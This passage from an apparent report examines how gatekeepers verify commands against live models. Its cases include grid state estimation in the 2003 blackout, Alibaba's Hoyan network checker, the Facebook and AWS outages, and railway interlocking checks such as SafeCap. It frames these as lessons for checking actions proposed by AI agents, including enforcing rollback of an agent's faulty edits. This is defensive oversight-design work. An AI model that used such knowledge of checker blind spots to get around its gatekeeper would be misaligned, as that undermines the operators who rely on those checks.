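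Because of the missing estimates, MISO lost a chance to warn FirstEnergy. The investigators later found that at 15:05, just before Harding–Chamberlin tripped, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible events, but that it no longer could after the trip. MISO did not complete a successful contingency analysis of the afternoon's new conditions until about 15:41. By about 15:46, the only remaining way to prevent the blackout might have been to disconnect at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late.

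A working estimator might not have prevented the outage. The Task Force put more weight on FirstEnergy's computer failures and on trees growing too close to its lines. FirstEnergy's operators did not know for over an hour that their alarms had stopped, and the company did not routinely run contingency analysis after losing equipment. MISO regarded its own tools as still under development.

The incident suggests that a gatekeeper should switch to its backup once the estimate reaches a set age. At 14:00 the last good estimate was an hour old and still showed a large generator running that had since tripped. Someone must also be able to settle disputes about whether equipment is in service. At 15:09 a MISO engineer suspected that the Stuart–Atlanta line was out, but an operator wrongly said it was in service, and another 20 minutes passed before anyone called PJM, the coordinator responsible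 for the line.

At the time, owners had no deadline for reporting line outages to the data exchange for the eastern grid, and some updated their entries only once a day. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), MISO had until 30 June 2004 to finish its topology processor, which was to include a real-time view of its own lines and its neighbours' critical lines. MISO also had to show it could reliably run its state estimator and contingency analysis at least every ten minutes.

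### How good an estimate operators require

In its *State Estimator Standards* (2014), ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, required its estimator to converge in 97 per cent of runs each month. At one run every five minutes, that would allow about 260 failures a month, or almost 22 hours without a new estimate. Convergence is also a modest standard. An early draft, ERCOT's *State Estimator Standards* (2007), defined it partly as a mismatch of at most 15 MW summed across all buses, so a surplus at one bus could cancel a shortfall at another.

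A later version, ERCOT's *State Estimator and Telemetry Standards* (2017), limited how far estimates could differ from meter readings. At the 20 most important stations, estimated and metered voltages had to agree within 2 per cent in at least 95 per cent of samples. On equipment above 100 kV, power flows had to agree within 10 MW or 10 per cent of the emergency rating, whichever was larger, in 99.5 per cent of samples. On a line rated at 1,000 MW, the two flows could differ by almost 100 MW and still meet the standard. In 2021 an ERCOT committee recommended moving these standards into the main market rules (ERCOT, *TAC Report*, 2021), so the current limits may be different.

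These requirements don't show how accurate the estimates were in practice. They also test whether the estimates match the meters, and an estimate can do that while still being wrong about the grid. In the example where only the total is metered, the estimate would pass because it matches the reading perfectly, even though one line is open. A gatekeeper would also need to allow for the errors that the requirements permit. If a voltage estimate can be 2 per cent too low, the gatekeeper has to keep the estimate below about 103 per cent of nominal to be confident that the real voltage stays under 105 per cent.

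Researchers have trained neural networks to estimate a grid's state faster or from fewer meters, but such networks typically need retraining when the layout changes. A routine switching operation could therefore make the estimator out of date, as well as the data it receives. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) presents a network that takes the layout into account. In tests on a simulated Texas grid with 2,000 buses, it still gave reasonable estimates with one or two lines out, though errors were larger with two.

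### Joining the models of different companies

Power crosses company and national borders, so operators need an accurate model of more than their own network. ENTSO-E has 40 member operators in 36 countries. Each keeps its own network model and operating data, and shares a version in a standard format. The operators combine these versions into a Common Grid Model, which they use for coordinated planning and real-time security analysis. ENTSO-E's *Digital Twins* (2026) presents this as a mature example of what it calls a federated approach, in which models exchange data through common definitions but stay separate instead of merging into one central system.

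The rest of the paper is mostly a plan for extending that approach to other kinds of digital twin. It is aimed at managers and gives no update intervals, accuracy figures or procedure for merging and checking the models. It acknowledges that coordinating data, tools and rules among so many companies is difficult.

A merged model has to be consistent at the borders. If one operator's model has 1,000 MW leaving over a short border line and the neighbour's model has 900 MW arriving, at least one of them is wrong. Software can detect this kind of mismatch, or a line that is open in one model and closed in the other. It would not detect an error inside one operator's network that leaves the border flows unchanged. Each operator therefore still has to check its own part, and a gatekeeper that relied on the merged model would depend on all of those checks.

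Responsibility can be unclear even within one company. ENTSO-E warns that processes shared between departments often lack a clear owner and that companies have not properly defined their quality checks. It says someone has to be accountable for each new stream of data, and it recommends recording the origin of every change to a twin. With such a record, an engineer who found a wrong line setting could find out when it entered the model and which of the gatekeeper's approvals had relied on it.

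ENTSO-E also finds that the industry is much better prepared for cyberattacks than for accidental faults such as software defects and configuration errors. Protection against such faults is called functional safety, and no common European standard covers it for digital grid applications. ENTSO-E calls this gap "a hidden systemic risk". It wants critical functions to continue in a controlled state after a failure, which MISO's estimator did not do in 2003. Common formats could also let one flaw spread to many operators, whereas the differences between their systems now limit the damage.

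### Working systems and pilots

Many projects described as digital twins are at an early stage or do something much narrower than modelling a whole grid. ENTSO-E's main example of gradual progress is TenneT, which operates high-voltage grids in the Netherlands and part of Germany. TenneT's staff helped to write the paper. The company has installed thousands of sensors at substations and offshore platforms. For its failure forecasts and maintenance simulations, however, ENTSO-E cites a software supplier's case study and another supplier's press release. TenneT is still piloting real-time twins to support operators' decisions.

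In *Toward a Digital Twin of the Dutch EHV Network*, Aviles-Cedeno, Rueda and De Roos (2024) describe a model of the Dutch extra-high-voltage grid that they built with funding from TenneT. They used public data and had to assume many generator and transformer settings. The model is useful for exploring scenarios for 2030, but it had no live feed, so a gatekeeper could not use it to check which lines are open today.

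| System | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| State estimation and contingency analysis | Estimate present conditions and test the loss of equipment | Routine use in control rooms |
| Common Grid Model | Combine European operators' network models | In use |
| Swissgrid's line ratings | Calculate how much current lines can carry, from weather and sensor data | In use, according to ENTSO-E |
| MAVIR's line ratings, Hungary | Do the same with AI and no sensors on the lines | Pilot |
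| TenneT's maintenance tools | Forecast failures and plan maintenance | Partly vendor accounts |
| TenneT's real-time twins | Help operators make decisions | Pilot in an EU research project |
| Dutch extra-high-voltage model | Simulate 2030 scenarios | Research model without live data |
| Substation protection twin | Compare predicted and measured values to detect faults and false data | Under evaluation at four US substations in 2023 |

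A gatekeeper could start from the first two systems, which operators already depend on. Neither was designed to justify automatic approvals, so their failure rates and blind spots would matter more than they do when an experienced operator reads the results.

### Accurate now, wrong about the next fault

A live model can match every meter reading and still wrongly predict how the grid will respond to a fault. Suppose two solar plants each produce 100 MW at normal voltage, but one disconnects when the voltage reaches 108 per cent of nominal and the other at 112 per cent. Their meter readings are identical, so the estimator cannot distinguish them. If the voltage jumps to 110 per cent, only the first plant disconnects. Reading the meters every second instead of every five minutes would not reveal this difference beforehand. To tell the plants apart, engineers need their verified settings or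 a recording of an earlier disturbance, as in the playback tests that followed the 1996 outage.

The ordinary estimator also uses only the latest set of readings, so it keeps no record of earlier events. In northern Virginia in 2024, an estimate made between the second and third voltage dips could have looked the same as one made during normal operation, so a gatekeeper would have had to get the dip count from another source.

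The 2003 investigation shows that predicting a grid's behavior is much harder than matching its present state. Engineers spent thousands of hours comparing voltages and flows in their model of the eastern grid at 15:05 with records from more than 1,500 locations. Yet when investigators simulated that day's events, they found that assumptions in the existing planning and operating models were wrong. Customers' equipment was absorbing much more reactive power than those models indicated. NERC also found cases where planners and operators used different limits for the same equipment, so two departments could have disagreed about whether the same flow through a line was safe.

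Till and colleagues consider steady power flows the easiest behaviour for a twin to reproduce. Faults, breaker operations and customer disconnections are harder because the twin must also represent control systems and communication delays correctly. The largest twin of a real grid in their review covered 40,000 buses and updated itself from live measurements, but it could calculate only steady flows. *On Future Power System Digital Twins* (Zomerdijk, Palensky and colleagues, 2024) lists handling measurement and model errors among the remaining challenges.

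Most measured results are for small equipment. One twin of a home solar system detected panel faults within 80 milliseconds and identified them within 1.2 seconds. Those figures measure speed and give little indication of how often a twin of a national grid would correctly predict which plants will disconnect after a fault.

A gatekeeper could use its own actions as tests. If it approves an extra 20 MW from substation A to substation B, it can compare the predicted change in the angle between them with the measured change. If one of the parallel lines were open, the change would be about twice as large as predicted, and the gatekeeper could stop further increases until someone checked the line. But such a small change in power would not show how solar plants or data centres would respond to a short circuit.

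## Checking every change to a large computer network

Operators of large computer networks can predict the effects of changes more reliably than grid operators can, because software determines most of a network's behaviour and the operator can read its settings. Since 2018 Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, has used a system called Hoyan to check changes to the private network that links its data centres. Hoyan simulates the network after a proposed change and reports whether traffic would still reach its destinations. This task is close to a gatekeeper's, although the changes are proposed by engineers and ordinary automation rather than an AI agent.

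### Predicting a change before making it

A router forwards data according to a table that gives the next stop for each prefix, or block of internet addresses. Routers build these tables by exchanging announcements about which addresses they can reach. Each router's configuration file determines which announcements it accepts, alters and passes on. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage*, describe a network with hundreds of routers from several makers, on the order of 1,000 configuration lines in each, and on the order of 1,000 updates a month. Hoyan checks an update as follows:

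1. It combines the routers' current configurations with the proposed change.
2. It builds a model of each router from its configuration and from rules for that make and type.
3. It links the models as the real cables link the routers, then simulates announcements spreading until the tables stop changing.
4. It tests the resulting tables against the operator's requirement, for example that a certain prefix must stay reachable from certain routers.

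The linked models serve as the world model, and the requirement is the safety specification.

In one upgrade, operators planned to change the preference value of manually set routes from 1 to 150 on hundreds of routers. A router uses the route with the lowest value. On two old routers, routes learned from other networks had a value of 30, so those routers would have stopped using the manual routes. Hoyan found both routers before the operators made the change. It also audits the configuration already in use, and it once found that a new router had the same address as a smaller one. Nobody had noticed, because the new router was not yet carrying traffic. Once it was, traffic meant for it would have gone to the smaller router and crashed it.

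Operators also need to know whether the network would survive broken links. Trying every combination would take too long, since a network with 1,000 links has about 166 million ways to lose three. Hoyan instead attaches a logical formula to each simulated route, recording which links the route needs. Suppose router C can learn a route directly from A over link 1, or through B over links 2 and 3, and router D connects only to C, over link 4. The route reaches D if

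link 4 works AND (link 1 works OR links 2 and 3 both work)

D can therefore lose any one of the first three links, but not the fourth. Hoyan discards a route as soon as its formula requires more failures than the operator asked about. Checking routes across the whole network took eight minutes assuming no failures, and just under three hours allowing for up to three.

### Correcting wrong assumptions about routers

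The simulation depends on assumptions about how each router interprets its configuration, and router makers don't publish all the details. For example, one command removes private network numbers from the path recorded in a route. One make of router removes all of them, while another stops at the first number that isn't private. Because each router acts on its neighbours' announcements, a small error can spread widely. Ye and colleagues define accuracy as the share of simulated results that match the real routing tables. Before they corrected the router models, half of the prefixes had an accuracy of 50 per cent or lower.

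To find wrong assumptions, Hoyan continually simulates the network as currently configured and compares the result with the live tables. Tracing a mismatch to its cause is harder. In a simplified version of a real case, four routers were connected in a row. The first attached a label to two routes, and the fourth rejected any route without it. The second was of a make that removes labels by default, but the model assumed that it kept them. For one route, the mismatch appeared at the third and fourth routers, although the second had caused it. For the other route, the third router put the label back, so the tables matched despite the wrong assumption.

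Hoyan therefore also compares the labels and the messages between routers with the simulation, and finds the first point where they differ. This narrows the search to roughly ten lines of configuration. An engineer then corrects the model for that type of router, usually within tens of minutes. The most widespread difference was in how routers handle traffic that no rule covers, which potentially affected 87.5 per cent of devices.

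Six months after the comparisons began, 95 per cent of prefixes matched completely. Ye and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to incomplete input data. In 2019, the rate of incidents caused by updates fell by more than half.

These figures measure how well the model matches the network in its current use. Ye and colleagues test each type of router in the situations that occur in production, because they can't test every possible situation. A change that uses a feature for the first time relies on a part of the model that no comparison has tested. The 95 per cent is a share of prefixes, so it can't be the e in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula either.

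### Hoyan in 2025 and AI agents in 2026

*New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's network had more than 2,000 routers and millions of prefixes by December 2024. Operators now need answers in minutes, so Hoyan splits the simulation across ten servers, which takes 6.6 minutes for all the routes and another 3.6 for the traffic. High-risk changes still require manual design and expert review. Low-risk changes run automatically, and the automation calls Hoyan to check each one. The share of the company's network incidents caused by configuration errors has fallen from 56 per cent to 5 per cent, and most of those that remain involve settings that Hoyan does not cover.

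Some of the risks Hoyan found in 2024 came from routers that nobody planned to change. In one case, operators had prepared two routers for a move to a new network but left a rule out of one. The omission was harmless before the move, but afterward it would have sent traffic on a detour and overloaded a link. Checking only the planned change would have missed this.

Faulty monitoring data has replaced differences between makers as the main cause of model error. It caused about 54 per cent of the problems that Alibaba's engineers identified between September 2022 and March 2023, with faults such as missing routes or a map of links that did not match the network. Differences between makers caused less than 6 per cent, although the engineers found 16 new ones. Wrong line statuses could likewise become the main problem for a grid gatekeeper once engineers have corrected the plant models.

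The specification can also be wrong. One operator correctly described what a change should do but omitted the requirement that everything else stay the same. The plan passed Hoyan's checks but then altered other routes, and the operators had to reverse it. Alibaba now adds that requirement by default in some cases. A grid gatekeeper could not use so strict a requirement, because almost any action slightly alters power flows elsewhere. Someone would have to choose how much each quantity may change.

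When Alibaba began installing new makes of router, its engineers also started using Hoyan to test the equipment. After a change, they simulate the network again and compare the result with the live network's behaviour. If the two differ, they can roll back the change before they know whether the router or the model is at fault.

Researchers are adding AI agents to this kind of process. *Aether* (2026) combines agents with a digital twin and compares the network before and after a change, to check that the change has only the expected, local effects. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026), an agent edits faulty router configurations, runs a formal verifier and can undo its edits. The agent is instructed to "consider rolling back" if a repair breaks something else. A gatekeeper would have to enforce the rollback, because the gatekeeper's purpose is to catch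 the agent's mistakes.

### Checking only what a change touches

Hoyan has to predict the routing tables from configurations. Checking is much faster in networks where a central controller sends each router its forwarding rules directly. *VeriFlow* (Khurshid, Zou and colleagues, 2013) places a checker between the controller and the routers to examine each rule before it takes effect. The checker groups packets that every router treats alike and rechecks only the groups that a new rule affects.

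Suppose a network has three routers and 16 destination addresses, numbered 0 to 15, all reached through router C. If two rules on a router match a packet, the one with the narrower range applies.

| Rule | Router | Addresses | Send to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0–15 | B |
| 2 | A | 0–3 | C |
| 3 | B | 0–15 | C |
| 4 | C | 0–15 | Exit |

These rules create two groups. Packets for addresses 0–3 go from A straight to C, and packets for 4–15 go from A through B to C. The controller now proposes a fifth rule, under which B sends packets for 8–11 to A. The checker separates these packets from the second group and traces their path. A would send them to B under rule 1, and B would send them back under the new rule, creating an endless loop, so the checker rejects the rule. It doesn't need to retrace the other 12 addresses, because the new rule cannot match them.

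About 99 per cent of the realistic changes tested affected fewer than ten groups, and VeriFlow completed its checks within hundreds of microseconds. *Delta-net* (2017) reported an average of 41 microseconds on its largest data set, compared with 380 in earlier experiments with VeriFlow. At these speeds, a checker can examine rules as the controller issues them.

This works because the path of one group does not depend on the others. That is true in general, so nobody has to prove it again after each change. The method does not work for requirements that depend on the combined traffic of several groups. Suppose a link can carry 10 gigabits per second and already carries 5. If a new rule moves a group with 6 gigabits per second onto it, every packet still has a valid path, but the link is overloaded. Alibaba had to add a separate traffic simulation to catch such problems.

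Some changes, such as link failures, also can't be checked before they happen. When a single event affects many groups, VeriFlow may have to let new rules through while it checks them, and raise an alarm or remove a bad rule later. A gatekeeper could accept that for emergency repairs, but an AI's optional actions should wait for the check.

### Facebook's faulty audit tool

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a command meant to assess spare capacity disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another. Facebook had a tool that audits such commands to prevent mistakes, but a bug kept the tool from stopping this one (Facebook, 2021).

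An automatic safety rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, stop advertising themselves to the internet if they can't reach the data centres. The rule makes sense when one site has a bad connection and others can take over. But with the whole internal network down, the DNS servers at every site stopped advertising themselves at once, and nobody outside could find Facebook's servers. Engineers had lost remote access and many of their tools, so they had to travel to the data centres, where strict security slowed them further. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

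When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a company spokesman had nothing to add, so outsiders can't tell whether the tool mispredicted the command's effect, applied the wrong rule, or detected the danger and failed to block the command. A gatekeeper could fail in any of these ways. A small, trusted proof checker reduces the risk of accepting a bad proof, but the surrounding software could still let a rejected command through. Operators could test for this by regularly sending the gatekeeper harmless commands that it should refuse. They could also have separate software limit how much of the network any one command can disconnect.

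### The stale check at Amazon Web Services

The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) began with a check that gave the correct answer. The outage affected DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Customers' software finds DynamoDB through a DNS record that lists the addresses of its load balancers, which spread requests among servers.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the automation that maintained this record. A program called the Planner regularly produced new plans for the addresses, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, applied them. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. The table shows what happened to DynamoDB's main record in northern Virginia, using invented plan numbers.

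| Step | First Enactor | Second Enactor | Plan in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that plan 110 is newer than plan 109 | | 109 |
| 2 | Has to keep waiting and retrying | Applies plan 145 | 145 |
| 3 | Applies plan 110, relying on its check in step 1 | Starts cleaning up old plans | 110 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 110 because it is so old | None |

At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, a deletion left the record with no addresses. It also left the automation unable to apply any newer plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. They restored it at 2:25 am, but problems in other services lasted until the afternoon.

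The AWS engineer Craig Howard gave more detail in a talk, available as an automatically generated transcript that Kazuya posted as *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The first Enactor fell behind because it repeatedly failed to obtain the lock that allowed only one Enactor at a time to update a record. Each update confirmed, in the same indivisible operation, that the Enactor still held the lock, but the plan's age had no equivalent protection.

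After the outage, Howard's team built a formal model of the system and found that the original design was correct, but the running code had drifted from it in small details over the years. Howard said that even a formal model from the beginning might not have prevented the outage. The team used an AI assistant to compare the new model with the code, fixed the fault and had the automation running again in every region by 28 October. For a gatekeeper, this means engineers must recheck the code against the verified design whenever they edit the code.

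Later that morning, another outdated check led the automation to take some healthy load balancers out of service. They had failed their health checks because network settings were slow to reach new servers. In response, AWS planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. A gatekeeper's run-time monitor could need a similar limit if its alarms can disconnect equipment.

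### Right when made, wrong when acted on

Programmers call the fault in the Enactor a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Suppose a gatekeeper proves at time t₁ that action a is safe in state s₁. The equipment carries out the action at a later time t₂, when the state is s₂. The proof establishes

safe(s₁, a)

but safety depends on

safe(s₂, a)

As after the firmware reset on the rural battery, the certificate will still pass at t₂.

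On a grid, this could happen even without a delay as unusual as the one at AWS. Suppose a line has room for another 30 MW, and the gatekeeper receives requests for two batteries to send 20 MW each over it. If it checks both requests against the same measurements, it will find each one safe on its own and approve both. Together they overload the line by 10 MW.

One solution is to lock the state between the check and the action. This works for settings and commands that the gatekeeper controls, but not for customer demand or the weather.

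Another option is to make the action conditional on the state that the gatekeeper checked. Each approval carries the version number of the record the gatekeeper used, and the equipment's controller refuses the command if that number is out of date. In the battery example, both approvals might refer to version 7. The first discharge changes the record to version 8, so the controller refuses the second, and the gatekeeper has to check it again. For this to work, the controller must compare the number and accept the command in one indivisible step. The comparison would still miss a line that had just tripped if the record had not yet been updated.

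The gatekeeper can also prove that the action is safe in every state the grid could reach within a set time, and cancel the approval after that. Suppose it approves only one of the 20 MW discharges, leaving a margin of 10 MW, and the other flow on the line can rise by at most 2 MW per minute. That flow could use up the margin in five minutes, so by then the approval has to expire and the battery has to stop discharging, unless the gatekeeper renews the approval. The proof also has to cover sudden events, such as the loss of another line, to which the 2 MW limit doesn't apply. Enforcing the deadline requires reliable clocks, and investigators of the Iberian blackout found that some sites lacked them.

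A grid gatekeeper would need version numbers to protect against conflicting commands and expiry times to protect against changes that no command causes. Conflicts are also possible in Hoyan, which builds its base model once a day and adds each proposed change to that model. Two changes could therefore pass separately and still conflict, unless operators coordinate them. Comparing the network with the simulation can reveal the conflict only after it has taken effect. In 2025 Yuan and colleagues were still planning to add checks during a change.

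### Why grids are harder to keep modelled

A router follows its configuration file, so engineers can learn its actual settings by reading that file from the live router. NERC found that many of the settings in owners' model files for solar and wind plants did not match those in the field. Engineers can also compare routing tables entry by entry during normal operation, whereas a plant's response to a severe fault may not be observed for years. Alibaba runs its whole network, so its staff can read the settings, correct the model and reverse a bad change without waiting for another company. On a grid, these tasks fall to separate companies, and reversing a command won't bring back plants that have already tripped.

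Checks on a computer network can also be more local than checks on a power grid. A forwarding rule affects only the packets that match it, but opening a power line shifts the flow on many other lines, so a grid gatekeeper would usually have to include much of the system in each new check.

This advantage ends where a network's behaviour depends on something outside its configuration. A software update from the maker can change a router's hidden behaviour, and other companies' networks can announce different routes. The same configuration may also settle into different routes depending on the order in which announcements arrive. Hoyan can test for this by looking for more than one solution to its formulas, but Yuan and colleagues still count this effect among the causes of wrong predictions.

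Facebook also had to manage its electrical load as it recovered. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and engineers feared that restoring every service at once could endanger the electrical systems and cause new crashes. They brought the load back gradually, drawing on drills in which they had taken whole data centres offline. They could not have worked out a safe pace from a model of Facebook's routes, even a perfect one.

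## Railway signalling that is checked again after each track change

Railways also check commands before equipment carries them out, but the result depends on motors, wires and moving rails as well as configuration files. A device called an interlocking checks each command to a signal or a set of points (the movable rails that send a train onto one line or another) and refuses any that could bring trains into conflict. Interlockings date from the nineteenth century and are probably the oldest gatekeepers in wide use. They check commands from signallers and ordinary automation, not from AI agents, and apply fixed rules instead of calculating probabilities.

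In the first interlockings, pulling one of the signaller's levers mechanically locked any conflicting levers. Relays (electrically operated switches) and then computers later took over this job. Taylor, Iliasov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error* that a signaller once set the route by hand and a separate machine checked it. Today the signaller presses a couple of buttons, and the interlocking both sets and checks the route, so one design error can affect both tasks. An AI gatekeeper could lose its independence in the same way if developers gradually gave it the job of choosing or repairing commands.

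### General rules and local data

Most computer-based interlockings on British main lines use Solid State Interlocking (SSI), a design from the 1980s. Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs*, explain that every SSI site runs the same core program, which repeatedly reads the state of the track, works out a response and sends out commands. Engineers make the safety argument for the reading and sending steps once for each type of hardware. The response depends on a file of local data, which describes the site's signals and points and the conditions for using them. When the track changes, engineers rewrite this file but not the core program.

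The file is called data but reads like a computer program, and the people who write it can make mistakes. Belgium uses the same system. According to *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015), experts there prepared the data by hand and tested their own work before the engineer in charge reviewed it.

The general rules apply at every site. In simplified form, three of them are:

1. Points may move only if the track over them is clear and no route that uses them is set.
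2. A signal may let a train through only if the track ahead is clear and every set of points on the route is locked in the right position.
3. Two conflicting routes may not be set at the same time.

### A junction gains a siding

Suppose a line divides at a set of points, P1. A train continues on the main line (route 1) when P1 is in its normal position and takes a branch (route 2) when P1 is in its reverse position. The routes need P1 in opposite positions, so the interlocking can never allow both at once. Detectors report whether a train is on section A (which covers P1), section B (the main line beyond P1) or section C (the branch beyond P1).

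The railway now builds a siding off the branch, with new points P2 in section C. Section D is the rest of the branch and section E is the siding. The three rules stay the same, but the data changes.

| Item | Conditions before | Conditions after | Check again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1, main line | P1 normal; A and B clear | Same | Only if P2 has to protect it |
| Route 2, branch | P1 reverse; A and C clear | P1 reverse, P2 normal; A, C and D clear | Yes |
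| Route 3, siding | None | P1 and P2 reverse; A, C and E clear | Yes, for the first time |
| Moving P1 | A clear; routes 1 and 2 not set | A clear; routes 1, 2 and 3 not set | Yes |
| Moving P2 | None | C clear; routes 2 and 3 not set | Yes, for the first time |

A designer could easily forget to update the condition for moving P1, because the points themselves have not changed. If the old condition stays in place, the interlocking could move P1 in front of a train that already has a green signal for the siding.

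Route 1 may also need a new check, because a wagon could roll out of the siding, back along the branch and into the side of a train crossing P1. Suppose P2 in its normal position diverts such a wagon into a dead end. Many railways have flank protection rules for this. Under such a rule, route 1 would require P2 to be normal even though trains on route 1 never go near P2.

Track farther from a change should not need checking. In *Decomposing the Verification of Interlocking Systems*, Haxthausen, Fantechi and Gori (2023) give conditions under which it is safe to leave it out. They cut a track layout in two, add border signals at the cut and verify each part separately. If both parts are safe, so is the whole, as long as no route crosses the cut more than once and the cut doesn't separate points from the track they protect. Verifying a Danish line with eight stations this way took about 90 minutes,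 compared with four hours for the whole line at once.

Haxthausen and colleagues divided the network into parts to save computing time, but the division would also help after a change. Checking one small station, Herfølge, took 13 seconds. If engineers altered only that station and the cuts around it remained valid, they could in principle repeat only that check and keep the other results. The researchers also propose a library of small, already verified layouts, so that some stations would need no new check. With flank protection, however, P1 and P2 would have to stay in the same part, and the library has no layout with two sets of points.

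### SafeCap on British signalling data

SafeCap, a tool that grew out of research at Newcastle University, automatically checks SSI data against signalling principles that experts have refined through long experience. These checks are a substitute for proving that trains will never collide, which Iliasov and colleagues call almost hopeless because drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and some movements, such as coupling two trains, depend on people following procedures. A safety specification for a power grid would probably have to rely on a similar substitute, but with far less experience to support it.

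A typical interlocking has around 2^2,000 possible states, too many to examine one by one. For each principle and each way the data can change the state, SafeCap tries to prove that if the principle held before the change, it will hold afterwards. If these proofs succeed and the principle holds when the system starts up, it always holds. With about 50 principles and 10,000 possible changes of state, this requires about 500,000 small proofs. Checking three projects reported in 2021 took 3, 37 and 265 seconds on a powerful PC. The slowest had 190 routes and needed about 6.2 million proofs.

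At that speed, engineers can rerun every check after a siding is added, so they do not have to work out which ones it affects.

In trials on five real layouts, SafeCap found all 14 known errors, two of them genuine and 12 planted by its developers. The result is encouraging, but the developers chose to plant errors that violated the kinds of principle the tool was built to check. With only 14 errors, a tool that missed one in ten would still find them all about 23 per cent of the time.

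By 2021 SafeCap had checked 26 interlockings, 20 of them in commercial projects. Iliasov and colleagues sort its findings into errors, false alarms, deliberate exceptions (for example, to let a train join another at a platform), and "vulnerabilities", where the data was safe only because of a condition elsewhere. They don't say how many findings fell into each group.

Many false alarms came from shortcuts in the data. The interlocking releases the parts of a route in order as the train passes, so if the last part is free, the earlier parts must be free too. To save processing power, programmers often tested only the last part. A prover without information about the order of release will report a missing test, so engineers have to add the order as a further property and prove it too. Fewer than one in 10,000 provable statements now goes unproved, but with 500,000 statements, that could still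 leave a signalling engineer with up to 50 false alarms to examine.

The vulnerabilities matter most when the system is later changed. In one of the trials, an interlocking set routes at the request of a neighbouring interlocking without making its own safety checks. This was safe as long as the neighbour had already made them. But an engineer who later altered the neighbour, without knowing that anything depended on those checks, could have made both unsafe. A gatekeeper's proof should therefore list the outside conditions it relies on, and the people who can change those conditions need to see the list.

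### Work since 2023

Britain's railway formally approved SafeCap after the trials, and SafeCap's developers have since revised it in response to a large number of commercial projects (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *The SafeCap trajectory*). Its safety principles are now changing too. *Safety Invariant Engineering for Interlocking Verification* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for writing them that includes regression testing, which means rerunning old cases to make sure a revision hasn't broken anything. *Configurable Interlocking Verification* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) explains that railways follow different standards, which also change over time, and proposes giving each set of principles a unique name to show which set a proof covers. The principles therefore need version control as well, although they change much less often than the track data.

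The translation from signalling data to statements for the prover could also contain mistakes. *Proof Semantics of Railway Interlocking* (Laibinis, Iliasov and Romanovsky, 2025) sets out the translation's logical basis in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

An Italian group goes further and proves the general logic with a single proof that covers every permitted layout. In *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems*, Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues worked with the national railway operator on a system that authorises maintenance workers to go onto the line. They proved 25 safety properties, the hardest of which took 59 seconds in their fastest set-up. Each new site then needs only a check that its configuration meets the constraints the proof assumed. If a new siding met those constraints, nobody would have to repeat the proof. The group has not shown that the verified model behaves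 exactly like the program that runs in service, so a difference between the two could still go unnoticed, like the drift in the code at AWS. Its work on interlockings is at an earlier stage, and the case study by Cimatti, Griggio and Redondi uses a simplified logic.

Newer signalling can follow each train's position instead of relying on fixed track sections. Europe's Rail's *ERTMS L3 trackside with moving block Formalization* (2026) describes a general model of such a system. Engineers filled the model with real track data from Sweden's transport administration. The checks remained practical on the largest data sets, but they covered only selected properties.

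### The Waterloo collision

At 05:42 on 15 August 2017, a passenger train left platform 11 at London Waterloo on a green signal, ran onto the wrong line and hit a stationary engineering train at 13 mph. Nobody was injured. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) report *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018) found that the interlocking had received false information about a set of points, and traced the error to four wires that a tester had added two days before the collision.

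The points had three pairs of moving rails, A, B and C, which were meant to move together. Detectors on each pair passed a current when that pair was locked in position. Originally, one circuit ran through all three. In June 2017, during works to enlarge the station, engineers gave C its own circuit. This was safe because the interlocking required current from both circuits before it would let a train through.

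However, it left the "test desk" out of date. The desk imitated the trackside equipment so that engineers could test the interlocking without moving real points. Its designers had worked from drawings made before the change, so it supplied the signal for A and B but not for C. When this interrupted testing on 13 August, a tester had the two circuits joined with extra wires. The desk worked again, but the wires were still in place when trains resumed the next morning. From then on, current from C's detectors could make the interlocking register A and B as in position even when they were not.

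Nothing happened until about 01:40 on 15 August, when testers moved the points to reverse and back. C was clamped in the normal position under the engineering train, but A and B were free to move. As soon as A and B began to return, C's detectors indicated that they had arrived, and the interlocking cut the power to the motors at A and B. The rails at A stopped about halfway. Two trains entering the station ran over them from the other direction and pushed them aside without triggering a warning. The next train to leave crashed. Its driver had noticed the rails and braked, though drivers are not expected to do so on a green signal.

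The test desk was in effect a model of the trackside equipment, and it had gone out of date. The tester changed the real system to match the model instead of correcting the model. Several safeguards should have prevented this or made it harmless.

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Updating the test desk | An engineer acting for Network Rail, which owns the track, asked in 2016 why there was no process for this, but accepted an assurance that the head of testing was managing it |
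| Interlocking drawings | They left out the desk's 664 connecting wires, so the designers of the June change had no prompt to consider the desk |
| Risk assessment of the temporary wiring | Nobody did one |
| Earlier tests | Testers should have found more wires than the drawings showed, but nobody raised a query |
| Separate people to design, fit and test new wires | The tester designed the fix and probably fitted it too, and left no record |
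| Securing the points | The test plan required it for all three pairs, but nobody was given the job; C was secured for another reason |
| Counting the wires on each terminal | This was not due until the end of the works, and the undocumented wires would have made it unreliable |

SafeCap could not have helped at Waterloo because the interlocking there used relays. Its proofs also assume that the wiring matches the data and that points shown as moving together really do so, and both assumptions were false at Waterloo.

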